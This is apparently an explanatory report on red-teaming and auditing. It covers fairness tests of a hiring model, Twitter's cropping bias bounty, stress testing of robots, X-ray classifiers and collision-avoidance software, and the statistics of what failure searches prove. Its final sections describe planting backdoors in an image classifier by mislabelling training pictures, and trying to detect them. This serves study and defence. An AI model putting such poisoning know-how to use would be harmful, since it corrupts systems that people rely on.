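Suppose the employer hires a red team after seeing the ratio of 0.95. One tester wonders how the model treats people who stopped work to look after a relative, and searches the records for applicants with a career gap of more than two years. Group B has 20 such applicants, and the model rejected all of them.

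The audit could hardly have shown this. The model selected 380 of the other 980 applicants in group B, or 38.8%. If it had selected the 20 at the same rate, it would have chosen about eight of them, and the impact ratio would have been 0.97. Selecting all 20 would have raised the ratio only to 1.00, so the model's treatment of the 20 could not change the ratio by more than 0.05.

If each of the 20 applicants had a 38.8% chance of selection, the probability of the model rejecting them all by chance would be about 1 in 18,000. The result is weaker evidence if the testers had already checked several hundred other characteristics. The testers also need to check applicants from group A with the same career gap. If the model rejects all of those too, it is penalising career gaps in general, and group B is affected more only if its members are more likely to have them. Another possible explanation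 is that the 20 lacked a licence the job requires.

To find out whether the gap itself affects the model's decision, the testers edit 200 applications. They add or remove gaps and change how applicants describe them, but keep qualifications the same. The decision flips in 60 cases, or 30%.

The 30% figure covers only the applications the testers chose to edit, so it can't be reported as the share of all applicants the model treats unfairly. A sensible team starts with applicants who scored close to the threshold, because small edits are most likely to flip those decisions. Suppose the same edits would flip only 18 of the 1,800 decisions the team didn't test. The share for all 2,000 applicants would then be (60 + 18) ÷ 2,000, or 3.9%.

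The testers also chose the edits, and presumably kept using the ones that worked. The edited features don't occur in the same proportions among real applicants, most of whom have no long career gap. The 30% doesn't show who is losing out either, since some of the 60 decisions may have flipped from rejection to selection and others from selection to rejection.

The testers found 60 cases in which the model gave two different answers to the same qualifications. Each case is a valid finding, which the employer can check by running both versions. To estimate how often the problem affects real applicants, the testers would have to draw applications at random and choose the edit before seeing any results. That would be worth doing, but it would make their work much more like an auditor's.

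### Can a red team test for fairness?

In a policy brief for Data & Society, a research institute, Friedler and colleagues argue that red-teaming suits clear-cut flaws but works badly when the desired result is complex or contested, as with fairness. Without a precise and widely accepted definition of fairness, people will disagree about whether what the team found was unfair.

The employer could dispute the 60 flipped decisions by arguing that people's skills go out of date during a long break, so the testers changed the applicants' qualifications when they edited the gaps. Running the model again can't settle that disagreement.

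A red team can adopt one stated criterion. For example, it could agree with the employer beforehand that two applications which differ only in a career gap of up to three years must get the same decision. If changing such a gap then flips the decision, that is a failure, just as a leaked credit card number is.

This works well for criteria about individual cases, because a single pair of applications can show that the model has broken the rule. It works less well for the impact ratio, which is calculated over a whole set of decisions, so no single application can violate it. A red team could search for subgroups with low ratios, but if it checks enough subgroups, it will find some whose ratios are low only by chance.

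Choosing a criterion also means choosing between ideas of fairness that can conflict. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, with 500 qualified in A and 350 in B. A perfect model would select exactly the qualified applicants, so its error rates would be zero for both groups, but its impact ratio would be 0.7, below the four-fifths threshold. A team testing for equal selection rates would therefore report a serious failure in a model that passes a test for equal error rates. To bring the ratio up to 1, the model would have to reject qualified people from group A or select unqualified people from group B.

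People who agree on an aim can still disagree about the method. Bogen describes Upstart, a lending company that had an outside monitor check whether its lending was fair. The company and the monitor tried to determine whether a different model could have been as accurate with less disparate impact, but they reached an impasse over how to allow for statistical uncertainty. Even the impact ratio, which takes only one division, produced all those figures above 1 in New York.

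The reply answers part of the objection, since a stated criterion gives the team something precise to test, but people may still disagree about whether it is the right criterion. If the model breaks the employer's rule about career gaps, the team can report that, but it shouldn't report that the model is unfair. It has even less reason to call the model fair because no test found a violation. Friedler and colleagues warn against treating red-teaming as a seal of approval.

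Like red-teaming, a bias audit depends on someone's choice of measure. A law or regulator has often made that choice for the auditors, which helps them, but they may then look no further than the chosen measure.

### Scope and independence

Bogen's report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, places AI assessments on two scales that can be used to compare red-teaming and bias auditing: how widely the assessors look and how independent they are.

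Assessments range in scope from "exploratory" to "specific". In an exploratory assessment, people look for any harm they can find. A "structured" assessment follows a list of possible harms, a "focused" one examines a single harm in several ways, and a specific one applies one measure or checks one requirement. Bogen classifies open-ended red-teaming as exploratory, bias audits as focused, and calculating an impact ratio as specific. The audits required by Local Law 144 and the *Gender Shades* study are specific assessments.

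The 2023 DEF CON contest, with its 21 set challenges, counts as structured red-teaming. Red teams can also move along the scale between exploratory and structured testing as they work. The search that found the career gap was exploratory, while the editing of 200 applications focused on one suspected harm. Bogen complains that requirements for "red-teaming" are often too vague to be useful, because the word doesn't indicate how widely the testers looked or how independent they were.

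Independence depends on how much control the company has over what assessors examine and publish. A company's own red team has little independence, although it may have excellent access. An advocacy group probing a public website is largely independent but can usually see only the outputs.

Bogen discusses Local Law 144's auditors under high independence, because the law bars anyone who helped develop or use the tool, works for its vendor, or has a financial interest in the company under audit. That seems generous, since that company still has to commission the audit and, as Bogen acknowledges elsewhere, auditors who hope for more business may soften their findings. Gerchick's group found that one auditor issued verdicts of "passed" even where demographic data were missing for most applicants, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. This doesn't prove that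 the auditor was lenient, because a company with a bad result might drop the tool and publish nothing.

The terms of the contract can greatly affect an audit's independence and openness. HireVue, which sells hiring software, hired the audit firm ORCAA and published the firm's report, but readers had to accept a legal agreement to see it. The report didn't state how much influence HireVue had over the wording. Pymetrics, another hiring company, paid for its audit through a research grant to the auditors' university before they delivered any results. The auditors published the contract and budget, and the company could remove only proprietary information from the findings. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement as a conflict of interest.

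Because the scales are separate, a red team can be more or less independent than an auditor. Bogen's most useful advice is to use exploratory work to improve specific tests. In the hiring example, the employer could add career gaps to its annual audit starting next year, so that auditors check them every year even if no red team thinks to.

### Adversarial testing inside an audit

An audit can also include a search for failures. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for companies to audit their own systems before launch. It describes the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", a description that would not suit red-teaming. The process has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing (which includes adversarial testing) and reflection.

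They illustrate the procedure with an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when its model detects a smile. During scoping, the auditors consider who might use the booth and what could go wrong. During mapping, they interview staff and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing and ranking the ways a product could fail. One possible failure on their list is that the model may not recognise the expressions of autistic people, or of people from cultures with different habits of smiling in photographs. The auditors then learn from the documents that only about 22% of the people in the training photographs were over 45.

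In the testing stage, the auditors create inputs to make the model fail in the ways they have listed. They might take a photograph the model handles correctly and change one relevant feature, such as the person's apparent age. Raji and colleagues distinguish this from changing pixels in ways people can't see, though they think the two can complement each other. They also consider combinations of characteristics, since a model might do well on women and on older people but badly on older women.

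This is very close to red-teaming, because the auditors try to make the model fail and can choose their own inputs. They start from a list of expected failures, which narrows the search, but Raji's group expect the tests to reveal others and want the auditors to update the list afterwards. In the last stage, the auditors and engineers agree on repairs, such as training the model on more varied faces or letting customers take the picture themselves.

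In this procedure, Raji's group ranks each risk by severity and likelihood, and estimates likelihood partly from how often a failure occurred during adversarial testing. That repeats the mistake of treating 60 flips in 200 as a rate for real applicants. If the auditors photograph 50 older people in bad light because they expect errors there, and the model misses 20 smiles, they can't conclude that it will miss 40% of older customers' smiles. To estimate that rate, they would need a sample of ordinary customers.

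The procedure also doesn't specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable. If the model recognises 95% of younger people's smiles and 91% of older people's, the auditors have to decide whether to approve it. They also work for the company and so share its interest in launching the product, which Raji's group admit is a limitation.

### Twitter's bias bounty

Raji's group compare outside audits to bug bounties, in which companies pay hackers to report security holes. In 2021 Twitter ran a bounty for bias, offering prizes to people who found it in the model that cropped users' photographs. The model scored each part of a picture by how likely people were to look at it, and Twitter centred the preview on the part with the highest score.

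In September 2020, users began testing the model by posting long images with the faces of two politicians, Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama, at opposite ends. They found that the preview kept showing McConnell. Twitter replied that its own tests before launch had found no racial or gender bias. It then carried out a larger study, published in May 2021, which found that when the model chose between two faces, it departed from equal treatment by 8% in favour of women and by 4% in favour of white people.

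The bounty followed in August, at DEF CON. Twitter published the model's code, gave entrants about a week to show how it could cause harm, and let them decide which groups to examine and how. The scoring rules covered both harm from ordinary use and harm provoked deliberately, and took account of how many people it might affect.

Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, won the $3,500 first prize. Kulynych generated artificial faces and altered them step by step to raise the model's score. The faces tended to become younger and slimmer, with lighter or warmer skin and smoother features. A red team might use this kind of adaptive search to get past a spam filter, but Kulynych used it to find a bias.

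Like the edited job applications, the altered faces show what the model responds to, but not how often it crops people out of real photographs. The results also depend on the image generator. If the generator tends to change the lighting when it makes a face younger, the model may be responding partly to the lighting.

Other entrants looked for biases that Twitter's study of race and gender had not covered. One team found that the model tended to crop out people with white hair and people in wheelchairs. Another compared memes in English and Arabic and found that the model favoured the English text. A conventional audit could have measured either problem, but only if someone had thought to include it.

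The contest had less to do with fixing the problem. Twitter had started showing ordinary photographs uncropped on phones in May, three months before the contest, after users' complaints and its own study. That was a better remedy than retraining the model, because it let people decide what to show. But it meant the winning entry described a fault in a model Twitter was already using less. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter dismissed most of the team that had run the contest.

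Some later "bias bounties" weren't red-teaming on any of the usual accounts, because entrants built models rather than trying to make somebody else's fail. In 2022 a group called Bias Buccaneers, whose founders included Rumman Chowdhury, the former head of that team, asked entrants to build an image classifier that labelled artificial faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit organisation which she co-founded, later ran a contest to build a model that recognises extremist imagery. These contests may produce useful tools. An auditor with no demographic data, for example, might use a classifier to estimate it, although *Gender Shades* is a good reason to check such estimates carefully.

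### Audits led by users

The users who tested Twitter's previews had no contract, no access to the model and no agreed measure. Hong Shen and colleagues named this kind of testing "everyday algorithm auditing" in 2021. It often looks more like red-teaming than auditing, because people notice something odd, try variations and build on each other's results. It also has the same weakness as the 30% figure, but to a greater degree, because people share surprising previews but not dull ones, so nobody can tell from a page of examples how common the problem is.

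Michelle Lam and colleagues tried to make this more systematic in *End-User Audits* (2022). They worked with Perspective, a Google classifier that scores the toxicity of online comments. A participant rates a few comments, and the researchers' software uses those ratings to predict how the same person would rate many others. The software then shows where these predictions differ most from Perspective's scores. The participant investigates those areas and writes a report.

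Seventeen people without technical training took part. They found problems that professional audits had already identified and some that had received little attention. For example, Perspective gave low scores to veiled hatred and high scores to slurs that members of the targeted groups had reclaimed. One risk of the method is that the software may guess a participant's opinions wrongly and lead them to investigate a disagreement with Perspective that doesn't exist. Checking the actual comments before reporting them guards against this.

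A red team can handle the fairness objection by adopting one stated criterion. Lam's method instead has each participant judge Perspective by their own standard, so two people can disagree about whether Perspective was wrong on the same comment. Google would still have to decide whose judgement to follow, but it would know which comments people disagree about and who would be unhappy with each decision.

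## Searching for failures when there is no attacker

Suppose a warehouse buys cheaper lamps with a blue tint, and its parcel-picking arm starts dropping things. Nobody attacked the arm, but a team might have found the problem beforehand by trying out different lamps to look for one that made the arm fail. Several robotics groups would call that search red-teaming, and they use the term in the titles of their papers. Researchers who do much the same with X-ray classifiers and aircraft software call it stress testing.

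### The worst plausible condition

Let c be a condition, such as a kind of lighting, and let J(c) be how well the system performs under it. Let P be the set of conditions that could plausibly occur. The testers then want to solve

minimise J(c), subject to c ∈ P

This search has the same form as the search for an adversarial example, but it is limited to situations that could occur rather than to small changes. For example, lowering a table by several centimetres alters almost every pixel in a robot's camera image, but the change is allowed because warehouses have tables of different heights.

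The choice of P largely determines the result. Suppose the warehouse tests its arm in four kinds of light:

| Light | Parcels picked up | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96% | 5,900 |
| One lamp broken | 88% | 90 |
| Emergency lighting | 40% | 10 |
| Complete darkness | 0% | 0 |

The worst result for the warehouse's robot arm depends on which conditions the testers allow, even though the arm and the measurements stay the same. If they allow any condition, the worst is darkness, which the warehouse staff already knew. If they allow only conditions that occur in the warehouse, the worst score is 40%. If they also exclude emergencies because the manager promises to switch the arm off during them, the worst score is 88%.

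Gilmer and colleagues argue that when there is an attacker, the limit depends on what that person can do. Without an attacker, testers have to learn the limit from where the system will be used, for example from a parcel firm's records or a hospital's list of scanners.

In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how much the limit matters. They tested three robot policies that follow written instructions, using simulated tabletop tasks such as picking up the bowl next to the plate. Their program varied 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, camera and light, and some of the colours. If it moved the bowl far from the plate, a second program moved the objects back until "next to the plate" was true again. Without that repair, the robot could have failed just because the instruction no longer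 made sense.

Zhao's group searched for scenes in which a robot failed often but succeeded at least once in four attempts. Searches that began near the ordinary settings found hundreds. The group also drew each setting's value at random from its whole valid range. In 3,200 attempts, this produced no such scenes for one policy, about 29 for another and about 179 for the third, because the policies failed so consistently in the strange scenes that few met the requirement of one success.

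But Zhao's group set that requirement because they wanted successful attempts to use as training data, not really to check plausibility. A red team would want to know about an ordinary kitchen where the robot always fails, and would probably put it at the top of its report. Four attempts are also very few, since a robot that succeeds one time in five will fail all four about 41% of the time.

The training helped some policies much more than others. On difficult scenes kept back for testing, one policy's success rate rose from 38% to 82%, but another's rose only from 54.8% to 56.1%. All three policies became slightly worse at the ordinary tasks.

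### Predicting a robot's failures from edited pictures

Trying every condition on a real robot is slow, and some conditions are dangerous. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which conditions would cause failures before creating them. (Anirudha Majumdar, of Google DeepMind and Princeton, is not the Majumdar who wrote about critical thinking in red teams.) They tested two policies with quite different designs that had learned to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations. Each succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions.

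The team first chose twelve changes. Three were to the colour of the lighting and three to the colour of the table. Four added an object that partly hid the others, such as a laptop or a rubbish bin. Of the last two, one put a person close to the table and the other changed the table's height.

Next, they had an image generator edit pictures from the start of ordinary attempts, with instructions such as adding a large black bin at the edge of the mat. The generator made four versions of each picture. A second model picked the version that best matched the instruction, or rejected them all. This left 100 edited pictures for each change.

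They then used anomaly detection, which measures how unusual an input is. A policy converts each picture into a long list of numbers before deciding how to move. The team compared the list for each edited picture with those for the most similar training pictures, and flagged the edited picture if the distance was above a threshold. They set the threshold so that the share of ordinary pictures it flagged matched the policy's ordinary failure rate, about 35%. The prediction was then

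predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited pictures flagged

For example, if the detector flagged 80 of 100 pictures edited to show blue light, the team would predict a 20% success rate under blue light.

This method might not have worked, because a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene and fail in a familiar one. To test it, the team recreated all twelve changes in the laboratory and ran each policy at least 20 times per change, more than 500 trials in all. The predicted success rate was off by an average of 0.10 for the first policy and 0.19 for the second. The predicted order of the changes, from most to least harmful, had a correlation of 0.8 with the real order for the first policy and 0.7 for the second. The method correctly predicted that the first policy would do much worse with a different table height, which cut its success rate to about 10%, and that a person standing nearby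 would barely affect it. The training data included objects in many positions, so someone who knew this might have guessed the opposite.

Majumdar and Sharma's group describe an error of 0.19 as roughly what noise in 20 trials would produce. That seems to overstate the noise. If a robot's true success rate is 50%, the rate measured over 20 trials will be off by about 0.09 on average, so noise could explain most of the first policy's error but only about half of the second's. The second policy's predictions also depended on how many training pictures the detector used and how many neighbours it compared. A team with no real trials to check against might not know which settings to choose.

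The predictions were still useful. The group collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions that looked worst for the first policy: blue light, a blue table and the changed height. After further training, the policy's success rate in those conditions was two to seven times as high. It was also two to five times as high under other colours of light and table, for which the group had collected no new demonstrations. This suggests that some of the gain came from more varied data, and that a less carefully chosen set of conditions might also have helped.

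The method can't detect a danger that doesn't show in a picture, such as a parcel that is heavier than it looks. The edits were also imperfect. Changing the colour of the light left the shadows unchanged, and a new object could have different shapes in the overhead camera and the robot's wrist camera.

A follow-up from Google DeepMind replaced the anomaly detector with a video generator that simulates the whole attempt. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compares the simulated attempts with more than 1,600 real ones. For their best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would reduce performance more than a new background, and a new background more than clutter. It predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the videos.

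Choromanski's group also used the simulator for what they call red-teaming for safety. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!", and it shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. The real robot did the same when the group set up both scenes with props. The group had deliberately left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a separate filter could catch those without simulating the robot. The test therefore excluded the most obviously malicious users.

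### Reshaping objects until the robot fails

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the objects instead of the scene. A computer model of an object consists of thousands of small triangles. Some corners of these triangles served as handles, which the program could move, and others as anchors, which stayed fixed. Software then bent the rest of the surface smoothly to fit. A person could choose the handles, or a vision-language model could suggest them from four views of the object. The group asked the model to favour shapes that resemble real objects and are likely to make the robot fail.

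The search ran for ten rounds of ten shapes each. A simulated robot attempted its task with every shape, and the program kept the shapes on which the robot did worst and altered them again. The group ran this search for three tasks: grasping an object, pushing a USB plug into a socket and opening a drawer. For grasping, they used 22 items from a standard set of household objects, each of which the robot could already pick up at least a quarter of the time. A grasp counted as a success only if the robot kept hold of the object while lifting and shaking it.

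They also ran a stricter version that capped how far the handles could move on average. The table gives the largest fall in performance found in each search, relative to the original shape, so a drop from 80% to 20% counts as a 75% fall. For the drawer, performance is how far the robot opened it.

| Task | Fall without the cap | Fall with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping 22 household objects | 76.3% | 58.3% |
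| Opening a drawer | 98.9% | 44.7% |
| Inserting a plug, using position readings | 74.0% | 60.9% |
| Inserting a plug, using a 3D scan | 71.7% | 43.4% |

The cap more than halved the damage to the drawer task, with the same robot and type of search. But a cap on movement is only a rough guide to plausibility, for the same reason that a limit on pixel changes is. A small dent in the metal end of a USB plug would make it useless, while a much bigger change to the plastic body might just mean that another company made it. Goel's group sensibly anchored the end that goes into the socket.

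To check the simulations, they 3D-printed two of the altered plugs and tried each one 40 times with a real arm. The arm inserted the original plug 90% of the time, but the altered plugs only 22.5% and 55% of the time. In simulation, the rates for the altered plugs were 25% and 45%. Real grasping success fell from 80% to 30% with an altered mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% with an altered screwdriver, in 20 trials each. These results are good evidence that the failures weren't just quirks of the simulator, at least for these four shapes.

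Further training on the altered plugs raised the real arm's success rates to 90% and 82.5%. In simulation, training on the first altered plug lowered success with the original from 96% to 87.5%, while training on the second left it at 96%. Goel's group say the robot remained as good with the original plug, but in simulation this was true only after training on the second altered plug.

### A different scanner

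Hospitals have a similar problem when they buy new equipment, because a classifier trained on images from one company's X-ray machines may do worse on another's. A common check is to make the images brighter, blurrier or higher in contrast and see whether accuracy falls. It is hard to know how much to change them, because a slight change may have no effect and a strong one may produce an image that no scanner would.

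In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) replaced these crude changes with generated images showing, for example, what a patient's X-ray would have looked like on the other machine. They trained an image generator on X-rays labelled by scanner type and the patient's recorded sex, so that it could change either one while keeping the anatomy largely the same. The real images determined what was plausible, so nobody had to choose how severe the change should be.

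They tested 18 classifiers that detect pneumonia, each trained on images from one of two makes of scanner. For each classifier, they compared the change in performance on the generated images with the change on real images from the other make. The correlation was 0.93. Sharpening the image, the best of the simple alterations, gave a correlation of only 0.30.

The 0.93 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Switching scanners in one direction made the classifiers worse, and switching in the other made them better. The method predicted both effects correctly from the generated images, and with two such distinct groups of nine classifiers, that alone can produce a high correlation. The method scored only 0.49 for ranking the classifiers in the right order, where 1 is perfect. If the two groups didn't overlap, ranking the harmed group below the other and ordering the classifiers at random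 within each would score about 0.53 on average. So a hospital could use the method to predict that a new scanner would cause trouble, but this experiment gives little reason to think it could also predict which classifier would handle the change best.

It did better at ranking when the change was in recorded sex, with a score of 0.70. For mammograms, it predicted the direction of the change in 96% of cases but underestimated the size. The method also needs a supply of images from the new scanner, so it can't help with a machine that has only just come on the market. Those images don't need disease labels.

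Stammel's group never call this red-teaming, but their method is very similar to the one in *Predictive Red Teaming*. In both studies, the researchers name a condition, edit ordinary images to show it, predict its effect on performance and compare the prediction with real results. They don't search very hard for failures, since they choose a short list of conditions at the start and work through it.

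### Near-collisions in the air

Aviation researchers were searching much harder several years earlier. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted it as a failure when two aircraft passed within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

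Lee's group didn't look for the worst outcome, because failures "can almost always be reached" if the circumstances are strange enough. No car can avoid every driver who swerves into its lane at the last moment. They looked instead for the most likely way to reach a failure. If x₁ to xₙ are the chance events in an encounter, such as a pilot's decision to turn, and p gives the likelihood of each, the problem is

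maximise p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₙ), subject to the encounter ending in a failure

This reverses the earlier formula by requiring failure and searching for greater plausibility. The testers therefore don't need to draw a sharp line between plausible and implausible conditions, but they need a good model of how likely each event is. Lee's group based its model of two-aircraft encounters on radar records of American air traffic.

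A learning program chose the chance events. Its only feedback was whether the aircraft had come too close, by how much they had missed each other, and how likely the events were. It found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Ordinary random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters, given the same computing time, found none. These percentages don't measure how dangerous flying is, because the researchers started the aircraft in positions likely to lead to near-collisions.

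In some of the three-aircraft cases, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the software told all three to hold the same rate of climb. The developers already knew about this and were working on it. In other cases, a pilot suddenly flew at a passing aircraft. Lee's group thought this was even rarer in reality than in their model, because the simulator left out the early warnings that pilots get about nearby traffic. The developers could have made the software step in sooner, but it would then have interrupted many pilots who were in no danger, so whether such a case needs fixing depends on how likely it is.

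*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives another reason to look for the most likely failure, which is that its probability is an upper limit on the probability of every other failure. The total probability of failure can still be much higher. A thousand failures, each with a probability of one in a million, add up to about one in a thousand. The limit also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and Koren and colleagues warn that it can get stuck on a less likely one.

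### Does red-teaming need an attacker?

The best argument that red-teaming doesn't require a real attacker comes from the aircraft study. Lee's group write that their program "acts as an adversary" to the system, although none of the simulated pilots wants a collision. The tester plays the opponent, even if there isn't a real one. This made a practical difference, because the program found near-collisions that random simulation missed. It would be odd to call the same search red-teaming only if one of the pilots were trying to cause a collision.

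The repair may not depend on whether anyone intended the failure either. If blue light makes a robot arm drop parcels, the warehouse needs a better control policy for the arm or different lamps, whether a manager installed the blue ones to save money or a saboteur installed them to cause failures.

On the other hand, "stress testing" is already a good name for this work, and Lee's group show that it can cover an adaptive search. The term "red-teaming" may also mislead buyers. A warehouse operator who hears that its robot arm has been "red-teamed" might reasonably assume that somebody tried to take control of it over the network. Goel's group cite cybersecurity as their inspiration, but their experiments included no attacker.

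An opponent also differs from bad luck in being able to choose the worst condition every time. Suppose the arm in the earlier example attempts 100 parcels an hour. Over a year it would fail to pick up about 25,300, including 23,600 in normal light, because the light is nearly always normal. Emergency lighting would account for only 600. But a saboteur who kept the emergency lighting on all year would cause 360,000 failures. The worst condition is the right thing to look for if someone might exploit it. If nobody will, the warehouse would do better to start with the 4% of parcels that the arm fails to pick up in normal light.

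This is a good reason to state whether a test assumed an attacker, but not to reserve the word "red-teaming" for tests that did. Researchers also use "attack" for tests that don't assume an attacker. In *CoRPA*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) describe an "adversarial attack" in which they altered the findings in chest X-ray reports to imitate clinicians' unintentional mistakes, then used an image generator to create matching X-rays.

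If red-teaming means looking for failure with the freedom to change course, the labels on these studies are almost backwards. Adaptive stress testing fits the term well because each simulated encounter guides the next. Goel's and Zhao's searches also adapt, but only within the kinds of change their designers allowed. *Predictive Red Teaming* fits less well because the team chose its twelve conditions once and never revised them. The paper acknowledges this limitation and suggests that a later version could start with a few conditions and then explore others similar to those that looked worst.

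## What a red-team result can and cannot prove

If a red team gets twelve phishing pages past a company's detector, that proves only that the detector has a weakness. To learn how often the detector misses phishing pages, the company needs to test it on a random sample of them. Even after engineers have dealt with those twelve, the detector may still have other serious weaknesses, and no amount of red-teaming can rule them out.

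*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) makes much the same distinction for systems such as aircraft and self-driving cars. It calls the search for a case that breaks a safety rule "falsification" and treats estimating the probability of failure as a separate task. It leaves out formal verification, which aims to prove that a system is safe under all conditions but often doesn't work on large systems.

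### One failure is enough

If a system must never do something, a single example of it doing so proves that it fails that requirement. It doesn't matter whether the testers found the example by skill or luck, or how many attempts failed first, so a red team can choose its cases freely and still produce solid findings.

The example must be a real failure, meaning that people accept the testers' view of the right answer and the system should handle the input. If a robot arm drops one parcel under blue light, the testers have shown that it can drop parcels, but they need repeated trials to show that the light makes a difference.

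A red-team result also can't show, by itself, what caused a failure. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency, spent several years testing methods for detecting backdoors, or trojans, in AI models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that models nobody had tampered with often contained "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts learned in training, such as associating cows with grass. Detectors sometimes mistook these for planted backdoors. A tester who finds that a sticker makes a classifier misread pictures has therefore found a weakness, but hasn't shown that anyone planted it.

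### Three hundred trials without a failure

Suppose the company draws 300 phishing pages at random from all those its users met last month, and the detector catches every one. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. With 95% confidence, the company can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate it can't rule out is the solution of

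(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is p = 0.0099, or about 1%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the limit for n trials is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths from new keyhole operations. They give it for series of more than 30 patients.

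A limit of 1% may not be very reassuring. If users meet 100,000 phishing pages a month, the detector could be missing up to 1,000 of them. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, the company would need to test 300,000 random pages without a miss. The limit also applies only to the sample as a whole. If 15 of the 300 pages imitated small local banks, the detector could be missing up to 18% of such pages.

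The calculation is invalid if testers choose the pages, because it assumes that every page users encounter had the same chance of selection. Suppose the detector misses 5% of phishing pages, all of them fake parcel-delivery notices. Testers who expect criminals to imitate banks build 300 fake bank pages, and the detector catches them all. The rule of three would put the miss rate below 1%, although it is actually 5%. Testing another 30,000 bank pages would lower the calculated limit without making it more accurate. Near-copies also distort the result, because 300 variations on ten original pages are closer to ten trials than to 300.

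Choosing cases can equally make failures look too common, as it did with the edited job applications. But testers can concentrate on difficult cases and still estimate a rate if they know how common each kind is. For example, night scenes might make up 2% of what a car's pedestrian detector sees. Testers draw 200 night scenes and 100 day scenes at random, and the detector fails in 20 of the night scenes and none of the day scenes. The raw failure rate is 20 in 300, or 6.7%. Weighting each result by how common such scenes are gives

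0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0% = 0.2%

This estimate is less precise than it looks. A hundred daytime scenes without a failure rule out only a daytime failure rate above 3%, so the overall rate could also be about 3%.

Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual cases, giving less weight to those that the search tried more often than they occur in reality. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems...* (2024) notes that searches designed only to find failures tend to settle on one and leave the others unexplored. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the probability of failure also finds individual failures, including the most likely one, because the process maps where failures occur.

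Like adaptive stress testing, these methods need a good model of how likely each case is, which is hard to get when attackers change tactics. The miss rate on last month's pages therefore depends on what criminals sent that month as well as on the detector.

### Looking for planted flaws

When a red team finds nothing, the owner needs to know how likely the team was to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a particular kind of flaw. If the team would find nine out of ten such flaws, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. If the team would find only half of them, the chance is still 33%.

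Normally nobody knows what share of a real model's flaws a red team finds, because nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers can get around this by planting flaws themselves. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors, or trojans, in a classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. They did this by mislabelling a small share of the training pictures, about one in 3,000 for most of the trojans.

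Four of the trojans responded to a small patch pasted onto the picture, four to a change in the style of the whole picture, and four to an ordinary object in the scene. For example, the classifier usually labeled a picture "bullfrog" when it had a smiley face pasted on. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, and a normal test set would not have revealed what the triggers were.

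Casper's group first tried 16 attribution methods, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced a classifier's answer. They gave these methods a large advantage by supplying pictures that already contained one of the patches. They then measured how well the highlighting matched the patch's position, and compared it with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using information about the classifier. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and measures how the classifier's score changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average.

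Feature-synthesis methods construct images that push the classifier towards a chosen answer, so they don't need a picture that contains the trigger. Casper's group tested seven existing methods and two of their own. For each method, 100 people looked at ten of its images per trojan and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%. On average, people picked the right trigger no more than half the time with any of the nine methods, and none worked on the style trojans. Showing people the images from all nine together gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin.

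*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best single method in a follow-up contest scored 49%. Even that overstates the method's success. If people who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, only about 42% recognised it. The methods also targeted the known wrong answer that each trojan caused, whereas a real team would first have to work out which of the 1,000 categories was suspect.

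One entry in the 2024 contest set a new record on the same 12 trojans. Entrants also looked for four secret trojans triggered by objects, and two of the five entries found all four. This is encouraging, but the entrants knew there were four to find. Both entries that found them all also compared the classifier with a clean one, which a red team testing a commercial product seldom has.

Detailed figures are available for FEUD, a contest entry that used an image generator to make the reconstructed triggers easier to recognise. It had the second-highest average score, and Reese and colleagues report how many people recognised each trigger:

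| Type of trigger | How often the trigger worked | People who recognised it using FEUD |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92–98% | 17%, 45%, 82%, 92% |
| Style | 82–100% | 5%, 5%, 13%, 27% |
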